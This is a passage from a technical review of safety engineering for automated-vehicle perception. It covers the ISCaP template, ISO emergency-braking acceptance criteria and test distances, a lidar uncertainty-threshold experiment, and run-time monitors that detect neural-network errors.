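Salay and colleagues suggest finding the conditions with CV-HAZOP, a method that uses guide words to list ways something can disturb computer vision. Weather records or vehicle sales figures can then show how common some of these conditions are.

The last step is a formula that converts the probability of a sequence into the probability of an error in a single image, which the team can measure. In the pedestrian example, the measure might be the share of night-time images in which the detector misses a pedestrian in the lane within 40 metres. A cyclist missed on the far side of the road would not count towards it. (The printed definition counts the images without the hazardous error, but the case study uses the share with it.)

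### The stopped-car case study

Salay and colleagues apply the template to a car that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h and receives 10 lidar frames a second. They test PointPillars, a network that detects objects in lidar data, on the KITTI data set, which was recorded on clear summer days in and around Karlsruhe.

Using physics and simulation, they found that an interruption in braking of 0.48 seconds can be enough to cause a crash if it comes at the worst moment. That is about five frames. A tracker keeps a detected car in memory and drops it only after nine consecutive misses, so the detector must miss the stopped car in at least 5 + 9 = 14 frames. The longest approach lasts 55 frames. If each frame has an independent miss probability p, the probability of at least 14 misses is

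Σ C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames from 55. The researchers calculated this separately for crowded scenes, which they defined as scenes with more than 10 objects within 40 metres.

| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate at 99 percent confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
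| Probability of at least 14 misses, using the upper limit | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper limit on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 0.0000112 | 0.0000886 |

The total is about one hazardous sequence in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres, so about 0.22 percent of frames end an approach. They multiply the two rates to get a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

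The car receives 36,000 frames an hour, so the result allows one crash in about 5,000 kilometres, which no car maker could accept. The true crash rate may be much lower, since a stopped car won't be waiting at every intersection and 14 scattered misses may do no harm. The study demonstrates the method and does not claim that the detector is safe.

Although their measured miss rate is slightly lower, crowded scenes contribute almost 90 percent of the total because their small sample leaves a wide margin of uncertainty. With 1,500 crowded frames and the same measured rate, the probability of 14 misses would fall from about 0.2 percent to about 0.0003 percent. A team could therefore improve its safety case considerably by collecting more data, without changing the detector.

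The small sample also makes the result less conservative than it looks. A miss rate of 4.5 percent in 67 frames means three misses, too few for the normal approximation that Salay and colleagues used. An exact binomial calculation raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 11 percent to about 15 percent. The probability of 14 misses in a crowded scene then rises to almost 4 percent, and the total becomes about 16 times larger.

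### What happens when the detector changes

Salay and colleagues count it as a practical advantage that the scenarios, hazardous patterns and conditions depend on the perception task, not on the network that performs it. After retraining, the team can keep this analysis, run the new network on the same test sets, enter the new miss rates and recalculate the totals. This would help the teams that Saeeda and Abraham interviewed, whose evidence goes out of date with every new version.

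A team can use the template to work down from the limit on crashes and set requirements for a detector that does not exist yet. The team can also work up from test results to see which pattern or condition contributes most to the risk, and improve the detector there.

The stability has limits. The Bosch engineers warn that a team that reuses a test set after every retraining gradually fits the network to that set. A new network may also have weaknesses that the old conditions don't separate. If a retrained detector became worse at finding white vans, for instance, an argument divided into crowded and other scenes would hide the problem in its averages. The researchers chose crowded scenes because they expected more misses there, but the measured rates didn't confirm this. A change to the brakes, the tracker or the top speed also alters the hazardous pattern.

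### Are the patterns complete?

The team has to decide how much of the budget to reserve for unlisted patterns. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US government list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6 percent. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same kinds of situations as human drivers. They may not, since an automated car might brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there, which a person rarely does. The case study doesn't set a share for unlisted patterns because it covers only one pattern.

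A pattern can also leave out errors within a known scenario. The case study considers only missed detections and assumes that the car perceives everything else about a detected vehicle correctly. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which several sensors in an Uber test car detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not assign her one consistent object class. A team that counted only missed detections might have found nothing wrong. The 2022 paper offers a formal language for requirements on perception over time, which could help engineers describe patterns of this kind.

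### Do misses occur independently?

The calculation for the stopped car assumes that each miss is independent of the others. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this suits typical cars but not unusual ones, because a detector that fails to recognise an odd vehicle once will probably fail again in the next frame. Suppose the detector never recognises one stopped car in 1,000 because of its shape. This adds only 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate, but the approaching vehicle then fails to brake in at least one approach in 1,000, ten times the total calculated in the case study.

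The assumption can make a requirement almost meaningless. In the pedestrian example, the detector may miss all 15 images in one of 100,000 encounters. If misses were independent, the permitted miss rate p would follow from

p¹⁵ = 1/100,000, so p ≈ 0.46

A detector that overlooks pedestrians in 46 percent of images would pass. To prevent this, the team has to test with image sequences or use a formula that accounts for persistent misses. Salay and colleagues want different formulas for typical and unusual cars, but leave them to future work.

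### Do perception errors depend on how the car moves?

ISCaP separates the movement of the car from the performance of its detector. This lets a vehicle engineer calculate braking distances while a machine-learning engineer tests images. Salay and colleagues included every frame with a car ahead in their test set, whether or not that car was moving, because they consider the miss rate in a single frame unaffected by either car's motion.

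For lidar in daylight at 40 km/h, that may be close enough. A camera is more sensitive to motion, because hard braking tilts it downwards and speed blurs its images at night. A test set full of nearby cars will also make a detector look better than it is at the distance where braking has to begin.

Rain lengthens the car's stopping distance and may also make the detector miss the pedestrian in more images. If the car in the pedestrian example can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs about 28 metres to stop, and the number of images in which it can safely miss the pedestrian falls from 15 to 8. The template can account for this, and Salay and colleagues note that poor visibility from rain or snow is more likely on slippery roads. But the team has to treat the wet road as a separate scenario and estimate how often it rains in that scenario, instead of using a yearly average.

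### Tracking and sensor fusion

The tracker contributes nine of the 14 misses in the case study, so the detector's requirement depends heavily on software outside the detector. It also depends on the tracker having already found the stopped car. If the detector has missed the car since the start of the approach, the tracker has nothing to keep in memory, and 12 misses are enough to make a crash unavoidable at the study's speeds and braking rates. The claim that no crash can occur with fewer than 14 misses is therefore wrong for a car the detector hasn't yet detected, although this hardly changes the total if misses are independent.

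A tracker can also make the requirement stricter. Some trackers report an object only after several detections in a row, to avoid reacting to false detections. Suppose the braking system needs three in a row, and the detector repeatedly finds the pedestrian in two images and misses the third. It will find the pedestrian in 10 of the first 15 images, but the car still won't brake in time.

When software combines camera and radar detections (sensor fusion), the hazardous pattern has to describe what both sensors miss during the same 1.6 seconds. A team could apply ISCaP to the combined output, but it would still have to divide the resulting requirement between camera and radar, which requires knowing how often they fail together. Sensors also work at different rates, and the current template does not cover cases such as a tracker Salay and colleagues mention, which receives 30 camera images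 and 10 lidar frames a second and produces 20 outputs.

### How others have used the method

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied ISCaP to the same stopped-car scenario, using the BDD100k data set and a different detector, the camera network YOLOv5. Their software sorted the images into ten groups by weather, surroundings, time of day and image quality. The detector was unreliable in two groups, so they excluded these from the ODD. This extension is useful because it derives the conditions from the detector's errors rather than from a guess about crowds.

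Salvi and colleagues reach a final figure of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, more than 2,000 times the original result, but the two aren't comparable. They describe the same tracker and the same 14 misses, then use the miss rate for single images, about 23 percent, where the template calls for the probability of a hazardous sequence. They call it conservative to treat every miss as a crash. However, if a single miss caused a crash, almost every approach of 55 images would end in one. With the original formula, a miss rate of 23 percent gives at least 14 misses in about 40 percent of approaches, so using 23 percent underestimates the risk in this case. It also leaves out the step that distinguishes ISCaP from an ordinary image score.

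Other researchers have linked perception errors to vehicle failures without the ISCaP template. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) combines perception errors with traffic situations and the way a vehicle is used to estimate the vehicle's overall failure rate.

Neither of the stopped-car studies compares its final figure with real or simulated crashes. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* makes this comparison for its own metric, using simulations in which the detector's errors affect how the car drives. A similar check of ISCaP would replay real sequences of misses, including the persistent ones, in thousands of simulated approaches and compare the number of crashes with the calculated limit.

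## Numerical targets for emergency braking and lidar detection

A team that uses ISCaP starts from a limit on crashes set elsewhere in the safety case. ISO's example of how a developer can set such a limit concerns false alarms in automatic emergency braking. It fills Annex B of the 2019 specification, and Annex C of the 2022 standard covers the same subject. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the 2022 version step by step. The research was a collaboration between the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, which paid for it.

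### How many false alarms are acceptable?

A false alarm can lead to a rear-end collision or make passengers fall. To set an acceptance criterion for it, ISO takes human drivers as the benchmark. The function must not brake without reason more often than people cause rear-end collisions. If all the vehicles in a country drive M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

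B = M / A

In its rule on automatic emergency braking, NHTSA counts nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes in the United States in 2019. If American vehicles drove about 5 trillion kilometres that year, B is about 2.3 million kilometres per crash. The function could then produce one false alarm over that distance, which takes about 38,000 hours to drive at 60 km/h.

ISO recommends a high estimate for M and a low one for A, because both make the criterion stricter. Police figures give a low A because they leave out unreported collisions. The developer can add a safety factor. A second factor adjusts for rear-end collisions that happened after a driver braked for a good reason.

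Betschinske and colleagues point out that the comparison is strict in treating every false alarm as a collision, since often nobody is close behind. But it is lenient in assuming that the function could prevent every rear-end collision that people cause. If the function prevents only half of them and barely meets the criterion, it could cause more collisions than it prevents.

The criterion also covers only false braking, so a function that never brakes would meet it. *Vision Zero* (2019) explains that developers tune emergency braking for extremely few false alarms and accept more missed objects in return. A developer therefore needs a separate criterion for missed pedestrians.

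### How far the car must drive

The validation target of about 3/λ kilometres without an event, where λ is the permitted rate, applies to 95 percent confidence. For any confidence C, the general formula for the distance n is

n ≥ −ln(1 − C) / λ

Showing with 95 percent confidence that false alarms occur no more than once in 2.3 million kilometres requires about 7 million kilometres of test driving. A limit of 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, which is more typical for serious harm, requires about 300 million kilometres. A hundred cars driving day and night at 60 km/h would need almost six years to cover that distance.

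The confidence level makes a large difference, and the standard sets no minimum. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO's example uses 67 percent. At that level, a function whose false-alarm rate is exactly at the limit passes one test in three. Raising the confidence to 99 percent makes the distance about 4.2 times as long. (They give a factor of 4.6, which would fit a starting level of 63 percent.)

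*Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) describes a learned braking function that ran in shadow mode for its first 10 million kilometres, recording when it would have braked without controlling the brakes. Experts reviewed every such decision by hand. Ten million kilometres without a false alarm would support a limit of one per 2.3 million kilometres at 95 percent confidence, but a limit of 10⁻⁸ per kilometre requires 30 times that distance. The developers calculate the ratio of justified to false activations, which doesn't show how often false alarms occur per kilometre.

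Reviewers also have to decide which activations were false. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) warns that these judgements are subjective and can bias the result. If they classify one doubtful activation as justified, the count may drop from one to zero, which would reduce the required distance from 4.7/λ to 3/λ.

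A team may use the longer distance only if it decided before the test to allow one event. Betschinske and colleagues explain that extending a test after an event gives a bad function another chance to pass. If a team plans for zero events but would extend the test to 4.7/λ after seeing one, a function exactly at the limit has a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

The zero-event test also often rejects good functions. A function with a third of the permitted event rate passes only 37 percent of the time. Sequential testing, in which the team recalculates after every event whether to pass, fail or continue, avoids restarting from zero. But Betschinske and colleagues show that at 99 percent confidence it can require less distance than the ordinary test's minimum only if the team accepts about a 92 percent chance of rejecting a good function.

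Bayesian statistics can shorten the test by including the team's earlier beliefs, for example from a previous car model. The result depends on how the team expresses those beliefs. With a flat prior, which treats all event rates as equally likely, the distance for a limit of 10⁻⁸ stays at 300 million kilometres. With Jeffreys' prior, another common choice for a team with no prior knowledge, the distance falls to about 192 million kilometres, although the team knows nothing more about the car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until the profession agrees on how to include earlier knowledge.

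### From kilometres to encounters

A developer can reduce the distance by splitting the risk into parts. One way is to separate the false alarm from the harm:

harm per km = R · P(exposed) · P(uncontrollable, if exposed) · P(severe, if uncontrollable)

R is the number of false alarms per kilometre. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁸ severe collisions per kilometre, a car is close behind in one false alarm out of ten, its driver can't avoid a collision in a fifth of those cases, and half of these collisions are severe. The three probabilities multiply to 0.01, so R may be as high as 10⁻⁶, and the test distance falls from 300 million to 3 million kilometres.

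These probabilities are estimates too, and ISO's formula includes no confidence level for them. They may also depend on how the function behaves. For example, if it brakes falsely mainly in dense traffic, a car will be close behind in more than one in ten of those cases.

The other way is to count the occasions on which something can go wrong. For missed pedestrians,

failures per km = encounters per km · failures per encounter

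Suppose a car encounters a pedestrian it would hit if it didn't brake once every 10,000 kilometres, or 10⁻⁴ times per kilometre. To stay below 10⁻⁸ failures per kilometre, it must fail in fewer than one in 10,000 of these encounters. By the same formula used for test distance, showing this takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a failure.

In ordinary traffic, 30,000 such encounters still take 300 million kilometres of driving. The team can drive less only if it collects them faster, for instance by driving in city centres, staging them on a track or replaying recordings. It then has to show that these encounters resemble the ones its customers will have. The encounters must also be independent, so 30,000 images of 500 people don't count as 30,000 encounters, and neither do 30,000 runs at the same dummy.

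The number of encounters per kilometre also needs a margin. In the method that ISO includes, the error probabilities add up, so two estimates at 97.5 percent confidence together give at least 95 percent. If the team has counted 100 encounters in a million kilometres, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per kilometre. The permitted failure rate per encounter then falls to 8.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the team needs about 45,000 encounters.

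Engineers have also applied this idea to false alarms. Braking software predicts many collisions that don't happen and suppresses most of these predictions before it brakes. A team could estimate from recordings how often a false prediction leads to braking, and then count only false predictions in the new car. False predictions are more frequent than false braking, so the count becomes reliable sooner. If the recordings come from an earlier car, the team has to show that the new software makes the same kinds of false prediction on them as on the road. Betschinske and colleagues consider this step unsolved.

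### A dangerous condition inside a good average

Suppose low sun affects 2 percent of encounters, and the car fails in 1 percent of those. This alone produces

0.02 · 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per encounter

which is twice the budget, even if the car never fails in any other light.

A representative test would probably reveal the problem, because about 600 of the 30,000 encounters would have low sun, and the team could expect six failures. But if the test drivers worked mostly around midday and recorded only 30 encounters with low sun, the chance of seeing no failure in them would be 74 percent. The team would then report 30,000 encounters without a failure, even though the car would still exceed its limit on the road.

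To guard against this, the team can set a separate limit for low sun. If low sun gets half of the budget, its permitted failure rate is 0.25 percent, and the team needs about 1,200 low-sun encounters without a failure. It can record these deliberately instead of waiting for the right weather. The other half of the budget has to cover all remaining encounters, which requires nearly 59,000 more, so separate limits improve the evidence but don't reduce the amount of testing.

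Engineers can set a separate limit only for a condition that someone has thought of. Suppose a type of reflective rain cape appears in one encounter out of 5,000 and always makes the detector miss its wearer. That would also add 2 × 10⁻⁴ to the overall miss rate. A staged test will not include the cape, but 30,000 representative encounters from ordinary driving, though slow to collect, would contain about six. Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways of reducing field tests and concluded that none could fully replace them.

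Retraining makes this evidence doubtful. The developers of the learned braking function avoid some new drives by replaying recordings. The simulated car follows the recorded drive until the software triggers braking, and a model then calculates how the car slows down. Other road users continue as recorded, whatever the car does. This is reasonable for braking that lasts a second or two, but less so for a robotaxi, whose driving affects everyone around it. Recordings from an old camera may also be useless once the manufacturer fits a new one.

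### From an encounter to an image in an aircraft

A developer still has to convert the limit per encounter into a limit per image, as ISCaP does using hazardous sequences of errors. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses a shorter method for an aircraft.

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a restricted area. A camera films the view ahead, and a neural network detects No Entry signs. The pilots are also supposed to look for the signs, so a faulty warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one in 1,000 flight hours. Pai takes a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight from an earlier safety assessment and halves it because an aircraft passes two signs per flight on average.

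The network examines 12 images during an approach to a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is

Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

This reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 12.4 percent. Pai sets the requirement at 10 percent to leave a margin. A network that misses the sign in one in ten images would thus be good enough for a system that may fail in only one in 5,000 approaches.

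The result holds only if the images are independent, and Pai acknowledges that successive images from one camera are not. He argues that a developer may still use the assumption to set the requirement, but not to verify that the system meets it. That is a weak defence of the 10 percent figure. If a network misses one sign in ten in all 12 images and finds the rest in every image, its miss rate per image is 10 percent, which meets the requirement. But the system fails in one approach out of ten, which is 500 times the limit.

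Pai does keep the original limit per taxi operation as a separate requirement, and that is the one to rely on. Confirming it by direct testing at 95 percent confidence takes about 15,000 approaches without a failure.

He also calculates how many samples a developer needs to measure the miss rate per image. The number is

η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the tolerated difference between the measured and the true rate, and δ is the chance of a larger one. With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, the developer needs 26,393 independent samples. Pai calls this a pessimistic estimate, because the formula makes no assumption about how the data vary. But the samples must be independent, and 12 images of the same sign may provide hardly more information than one. In the worst case the developer needs 26,393 approaches. A direct test of whole approaches with the same δ would need about 34,500, so measuring single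 images may save much less work than it first appears.

Aviation engineers, like car makers who follow ISO 26262, usually set failure probabilities only for hardware. Pai also assigns a failure probability to the network in his fault tree. His calculation doesn't yet include false detections, which he says makes the requirements too optimistic.

### A performance target for a lidar detector

An October 2026 experiment shows these problems in real data. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) asked whether a detector that meets a performance target in one condition still meets it in another. Both had worked on the 2025 review of SOTIF research.

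Patel and Jung set a target for wrong detections of cars in lidar data. A detection is wrong if its box doesn't overlap a labelled car by at least half, either because nothing is there or because the position or size is off. The detector also estimates how uncertain each detection is and rejects those whose uncertainty is above a threshold. For each lidar frame, Patel and Jung calculate the share of accepted detections that are wrong. This share, averaged over all frames, must stay below a limit α.

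The detector consists of four PointPillars networks that differ only in their random starting values. It forms a detection when at least three of them place a box on the same object. Patel and Jung measure uncertainty in two ways:

- **Spatial uncertainty** is 1 minus the average overlap between the networks' boxes, so it grows when they disagree about where the car is.
- **Existence uncertainty** is 1 minus the networks' average confidence, where a network without a box counts as zero. If three networks report 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the fourth finds nothing, the result is 1 − 2.4/4 = 0.4.

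They trained one set of networks on KITTI and another on nuScenes, which also includes rain. The KITTI test data contain 3,769 frames from 45 drives, and the nuScenes test data contain 6,019 frames from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. The KITTI detector found 86 percent of the labelled cars. The nuScenes detector, which received only half its usual training, found 40 percent.

Patel and Jung compared near with far detections, clear weather with rain, and the two data sets with their detectors. They treat distance and rain as potential triggering conditions, because a distant car returns fewer laser points and raindrops disturb the signal. The comparison between data sets is a control, since the sensor, the location and the detector all change at once. They split near from far at the median detection distance, about 35 metres for KITTI and 21 metres for nuScenes. The weather comparison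 used daylight frames, 4,449 clear and 968 rainy.

### When the target applies

In the first of two steps, Patel and Jung use part of the data from one condition, such as clear weather, to choose an uncertainty threshold. Following a published method called Learn then Test, they start with the strictest threshold and relax it until a statistical test no longer shows, at an error probability of 5 percent, that the share of wrong detections is below α.

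They then use the same threshold on data from the other condition, such as rain, and calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there:

- If the whole interval is at or below α, the target is applicable, which means that the evidence shows the detector meeting it in rain.
- If the whole interval is above α, the target is not applicable, and the detector with this threshold fails it.
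- If α lies inside the interval, the outcome is not determined.

Patel and Jung fixed three limits (1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent) before they calculated any outcomes. They also fixed two looser limits (5 and 10 percent) to explore how the test behaves. They repeated the analysis with five random divisions of the data. All five use the same recordings, so agreement between them shows that the result doesn't depend on how the data were divided, but it doesn't add evidence.

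### Results by frame and by recording

When Patel and Jung counted every frame as independent, the test reached a decision in 168 of 240 cases. The clearest failure at the 1 percent limit came from using the nuScenes threshold for spatial uncertainty on KITTI, which exceeded the limit in all five divisions. Two changes of distance exceeded it in some divisions, and no change of weather exceeded it in any.

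At the exploratory limit of 10 percent, thresholds chosen at near distance failed at far distance, and thresholds chosen in clear weather failed in rain. This happened for at least one kind of uncertainty in at least four of the five divisions. At the same limit, the target always held when a threshold chosen under the harder condition (far distance or rain) was used under the easier one (near distance or clear weather).

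The transferred thresholds that met the 1 percent limit kept at most 29 percent of the correct detections. The detector made few false reports because it discarded most of the cars it had found. Patel and Jung count a frame with no accepted detection as free of errors, so some thresholds passed easily by rejecting almost everything. They therefore report, with every result, the share of correct detections kept, and call for a second target on missed objects. The false-alarm criterion for emergency braking also lacks a target for missed objects.

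The results change when each whole recording counts as one independent unit. Two nuScenes frames half a second apart show the same cars from nearly the same place, so counting them separately overstates the evidence. The test then reached a decision in only 5 of the 240 cases, and in all 5 the detector met the 10 percent limit. For each of the three limits that Patel and Jung had set as targets, the data were insufficient to show whether the detector met it.

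The reason is the number of recordings. The minimum number of independent units without a wrong detection is

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

which is the test-distance formula in a form for counting cases, with δ as the error probability. Patel and Jung use 5 percent to choose a threshold and 2.5 percent to test it. For each condition, a team therefore needs at least:

| Limit on wrong detections | Units to choose the threshold | Units to test it |
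|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 36,887 |

Only 24 of the 150 scenes in the nuScenes test data show rain in daylight. For a car maker, however, the numbers required at 1 percent are modest. At 20 seconds each, the 667 recordings of rain would total less than four hours, though each would have to come from a different occasion and someone would have to label them all. Any wrong detection raises the number of recordings required. At 0.01 percent, the requirement is about a hundred times as large, similar to the 30,000 pedestrian encounters in the braking example.

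### A common measure that missed the problem

Engineers often judge an uncertainty measure by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Patel and Jung checked whether this number falls when a threshold stops working:

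| Change of condition | Uncertainty | AUROC | Share of all detections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

AUROC fell with distance but not in rain or between data sets. In rain, the uncertainty separated right detections from wrong ones as well as before, but more detections were wrong, and they were spread differently over the frames. The average share of wrong detections after filtering rose from 9 to 17 percent. A supplier who tested only AUROC would have concluded that the detector was fine in rain. Between data sets, the uncertainty scale shifted. The networks agreed more closely on KITTI, so a threshold from nuScenes was too loose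 there and let through about 25 percent of the wrong detections instead of 8 percent.

These comparisons do not prove that rain caused the change, because the rainy nuScenes scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic. The rain label also covers both heavy rain and wet roads. The study tested one type of network on one class of object, and its nuScenes detector performed poorly. On KITTI, some detections counted as wrong may be real cars that nobody labelled. The method is therefore more useful to other teams than the measured rates.

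### Using the outcome in a safety case

Patel and Jung specify what can or must be done after each outcome. If the target is not applicable in rain, the supplier can set a new threshold for rain, which requires the car to recognise rain reliably, or use one threshold strict enough for both kinds of weather. The car maker can exclude rain from the ODD or add a safeguard in later software. If the outcome is not determined, the team has to record more data and treat rain as unverified in the meantime. This last rule matters most in practice because it prevents a team from presenting a lack of evidence as a pass.

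Patel and Jung don't derive the limit α from an acceptance criterion, so it has to come from somewhere else. If a lidar delivers ten frames a second and the detector accepts one car in each, a limit of 1 percent permits a wrong box every ten seconds on average, while the criterion for emergency braking permitted one false alarm in about 38,000 hours. Tracking, other sensors and the braking logic would have to stop nearly all of these errors from reaching the brakes, and the team would need evidence of how well each one does this before it could say whether 1 percent is strict enough.

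## Run-time monitors that detect a network's errors

Tests before release cover only the situations that engineers thought of or happened to meet. In the earlier braking example, 30,000 recorded encounters would probably include the reflective rain cape, which appeared once in 5,000. Suppose 1,000 other oddities each appear in one encounter out of 500,000 and make the detector miss a person. The same recordings would reveal about 60 of them. Even if the team fixed all 60, the other 940 would stay in Area 3, the unknown unsafe scenarios, and together cause a miss in about one encounter out of 530.

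Developers add a run-time monitor to make such scenarios less dangerous. The monitor only has to detect that the network's output is unreliable, even if it can't recognise a rain cape, so that the car can slow down or rely on another sensor. This moves a scenario from SOTIF's Area 3 to Area 4, where the car behaves safely in scenarios nobody has thought of.

### Five gaps and the strategies for closing them

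ISO 26262 and the 2019 specification both suggest monitoring functions. In ordinary software, these are sets of rules that detect a crash, a brief sensor error or an exit from the ODD. A network that overlooks a pedestrian breaks no such rule. Mohseni and colleagues counted this among five gaps between the standards and machine learning, and matched the gaps to strategies that safety engineers already used:

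| Gap | Engineering strategy | Techniques from machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| The network has no full design specification | Inherently safe design | Formal specification of some properties; smaller networks with simpler tasks |
| Engineers cannot trace requirements into the network | Inherently safe design | Methods that explain outputs |
| Tests and proofs cannot cover all inputs | Inherently safe design | Formal verification; searches for unknown failures |
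| Performance falls outside the test set | Safety margin | Training for robustness to new places, weather and image noise |
| Ordinary monitors do not predict a network's errors | Safe fail | Uncertainty estimation; error detection on familiar inputs; detection of unfamiliar inputs |

They thought inherently safe learned components were still far off, so they concentrated on the last two rows. Another strategy, procedural safeguards, includes measures that help the people in the car, such as a display of the system's uncertainty.

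The mapping puts each technique in a category that safety engineers already know, but it doesn't show how well any of them works. It also translates "safety margin" loosely. A bridge's safety margin is the load it can carry beyond what is expected, so a larger margin is better. Mohseni and colleagues define a network's margin as the difference between its performance in training and on the road, which a developer wants to be as small as possible.

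### Why confidence is not a probability of being right

The simplest monitor would use the network's own confidence. A classifier calculates a score v for each class and converts the scores with a function called softmax:

P(j) = e^(v(j)) / Σ e^(v(i))

The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as probabilities do, but the formula doesn't make them match how often the network is right. A large network can keep lowering its training loss by pushing the values for answers it already gets right closer to 1, and it then tends to be overconfident on new images.

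A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that outputs with 90 percent confidence are correct 90 percent of the time. Temperature scaling is a common way to improve calibration after training. The developer divides all scores by a number T before applying softmax, and chooses T so that confidence fits the results on held-out images. If the scores for three classes are 4, 1 and 0, the confidence in the first class is 94 percent without scaling and 74 percent with T = 2, while the order of the classes stays the same.

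This correction works only for images like those used to choose T. Softmax divides all the probability among the classes the network knows, even when the object belongs to none of them. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows a giraffe that a detector labelled as a horse with 0.96 confidence. Mohseni and colleagues explain that many common networks can become arbitrarily confident as inputs move further from the training data.

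### Three kinds of monitor

Uncertainty estimation measures how much the output changes when the network itself changes a little. In Monte Carlo dropout, the car runs the same image through the network n times and switches off a different random selection of its units each time. For a network that outputs a steering angle y, the monitor can use the variance as its score:

u = (1/n) · Σ (y(k) − ȳ)²

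where ȳ is the average of the n angles. It raises an alarm if u is above a threshold. One implementation for a steering network needed 128 passes per image, which Mohseni and colleagues consider too slow for many vehicles. If each pass takes 10 milliseconds and the passes run one after another, a car at 50 km/h travels almost 18 metres before the score is ready. Comparing a few separately trained networks is cheaper, and the lidar experiment on performance targets measured uncertainty in this way.

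In selective prediction, a monitor rejects the network's low-confidence outputs, meaning those whose largest softmax value is below a threshold τ. The developer can use labelled images to choose τ so that the error rate among accepted outputs stays below a limit. The confidence values don't have to be calibrated for this, but they must tend to be lower for wrong outputs than for correct ones.

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance. The developer records the list of numbers z that the network produces for each training example of a class, and calculates their mean μ and their covariance matrix S, which describes how the numbers vary together. For a new input, the distance is

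D = √((z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ))

For a single number, this distance is how many standard deviations the value is from the mean. If the training examples have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a new value of 16 has a distance of 3. The monitor raises an alarm if the distance to the nearest class or to the predicted class is above a threshold.

An invented example shows how to measure such monitors. A network makes 1,000 predictions, 40 of them wrong, and the monitor rejects 100 predictions, 30 of them wrong:

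| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of all predictions that the monitor accepts | 900 of 1,000, or 90% |
| False alarm rate | Share of correct predictions that it rejects | 70 of 960, or 7.3% |
| Missed errors | Share of wrong predictions that it accepts | 10 of 40, or 25% |
| Remaining error rate | Share of accepted predictions that are wrong | 10 of 900, or 1.1% |

With a stricter threshold, the monitor misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms and reduces coverage. If the monitor looks for unfamiliar inputs, engineers calculate the same measures by counting unfamiliar inputs instead of wrong outputs. The results can differ greatly, because a network may be right about an unfamiliar object and wrong about a familiar one.

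### An experiment with small photographs

SOTIF motivated the work of Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*. They consider it a major hazard to drive in surroundings too different from the training data, and argue that the SOTIF process should lead to a requirement for a monitor.

They trained four image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They then mixed the test photographs with 10,000 unfamiliar images at a time, drawn from Tiny ImageNet (other photographs), a collection of house numbers, or randomly generated coloured noise.

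They compared three monitors, all with the anomaly score

A = 1 − max P(j)

and a threshold below which the monitor accepts the image. The baseline takes P from the ordinary softmax. ODIN divides the scores by a temperature and makes a tiny change to the image that affects familiar images more than unfamiliar ones. OpenMax adjusts the values by comparing the image with training examples, and adds an "unknown" class.

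One of the measures, FPR95, is the share of familiar images the monitor rejects when its threshold is strict enough to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones. For ODIN, the results were:

| Network | Other photographs | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 56% | 10% | 8% |
| VGG16 | 61% | 45% | 99.8% |
| WRN-28 | 48% | 42% | 0.5% |
| WRN-40 | 63% | 34% | 27% |

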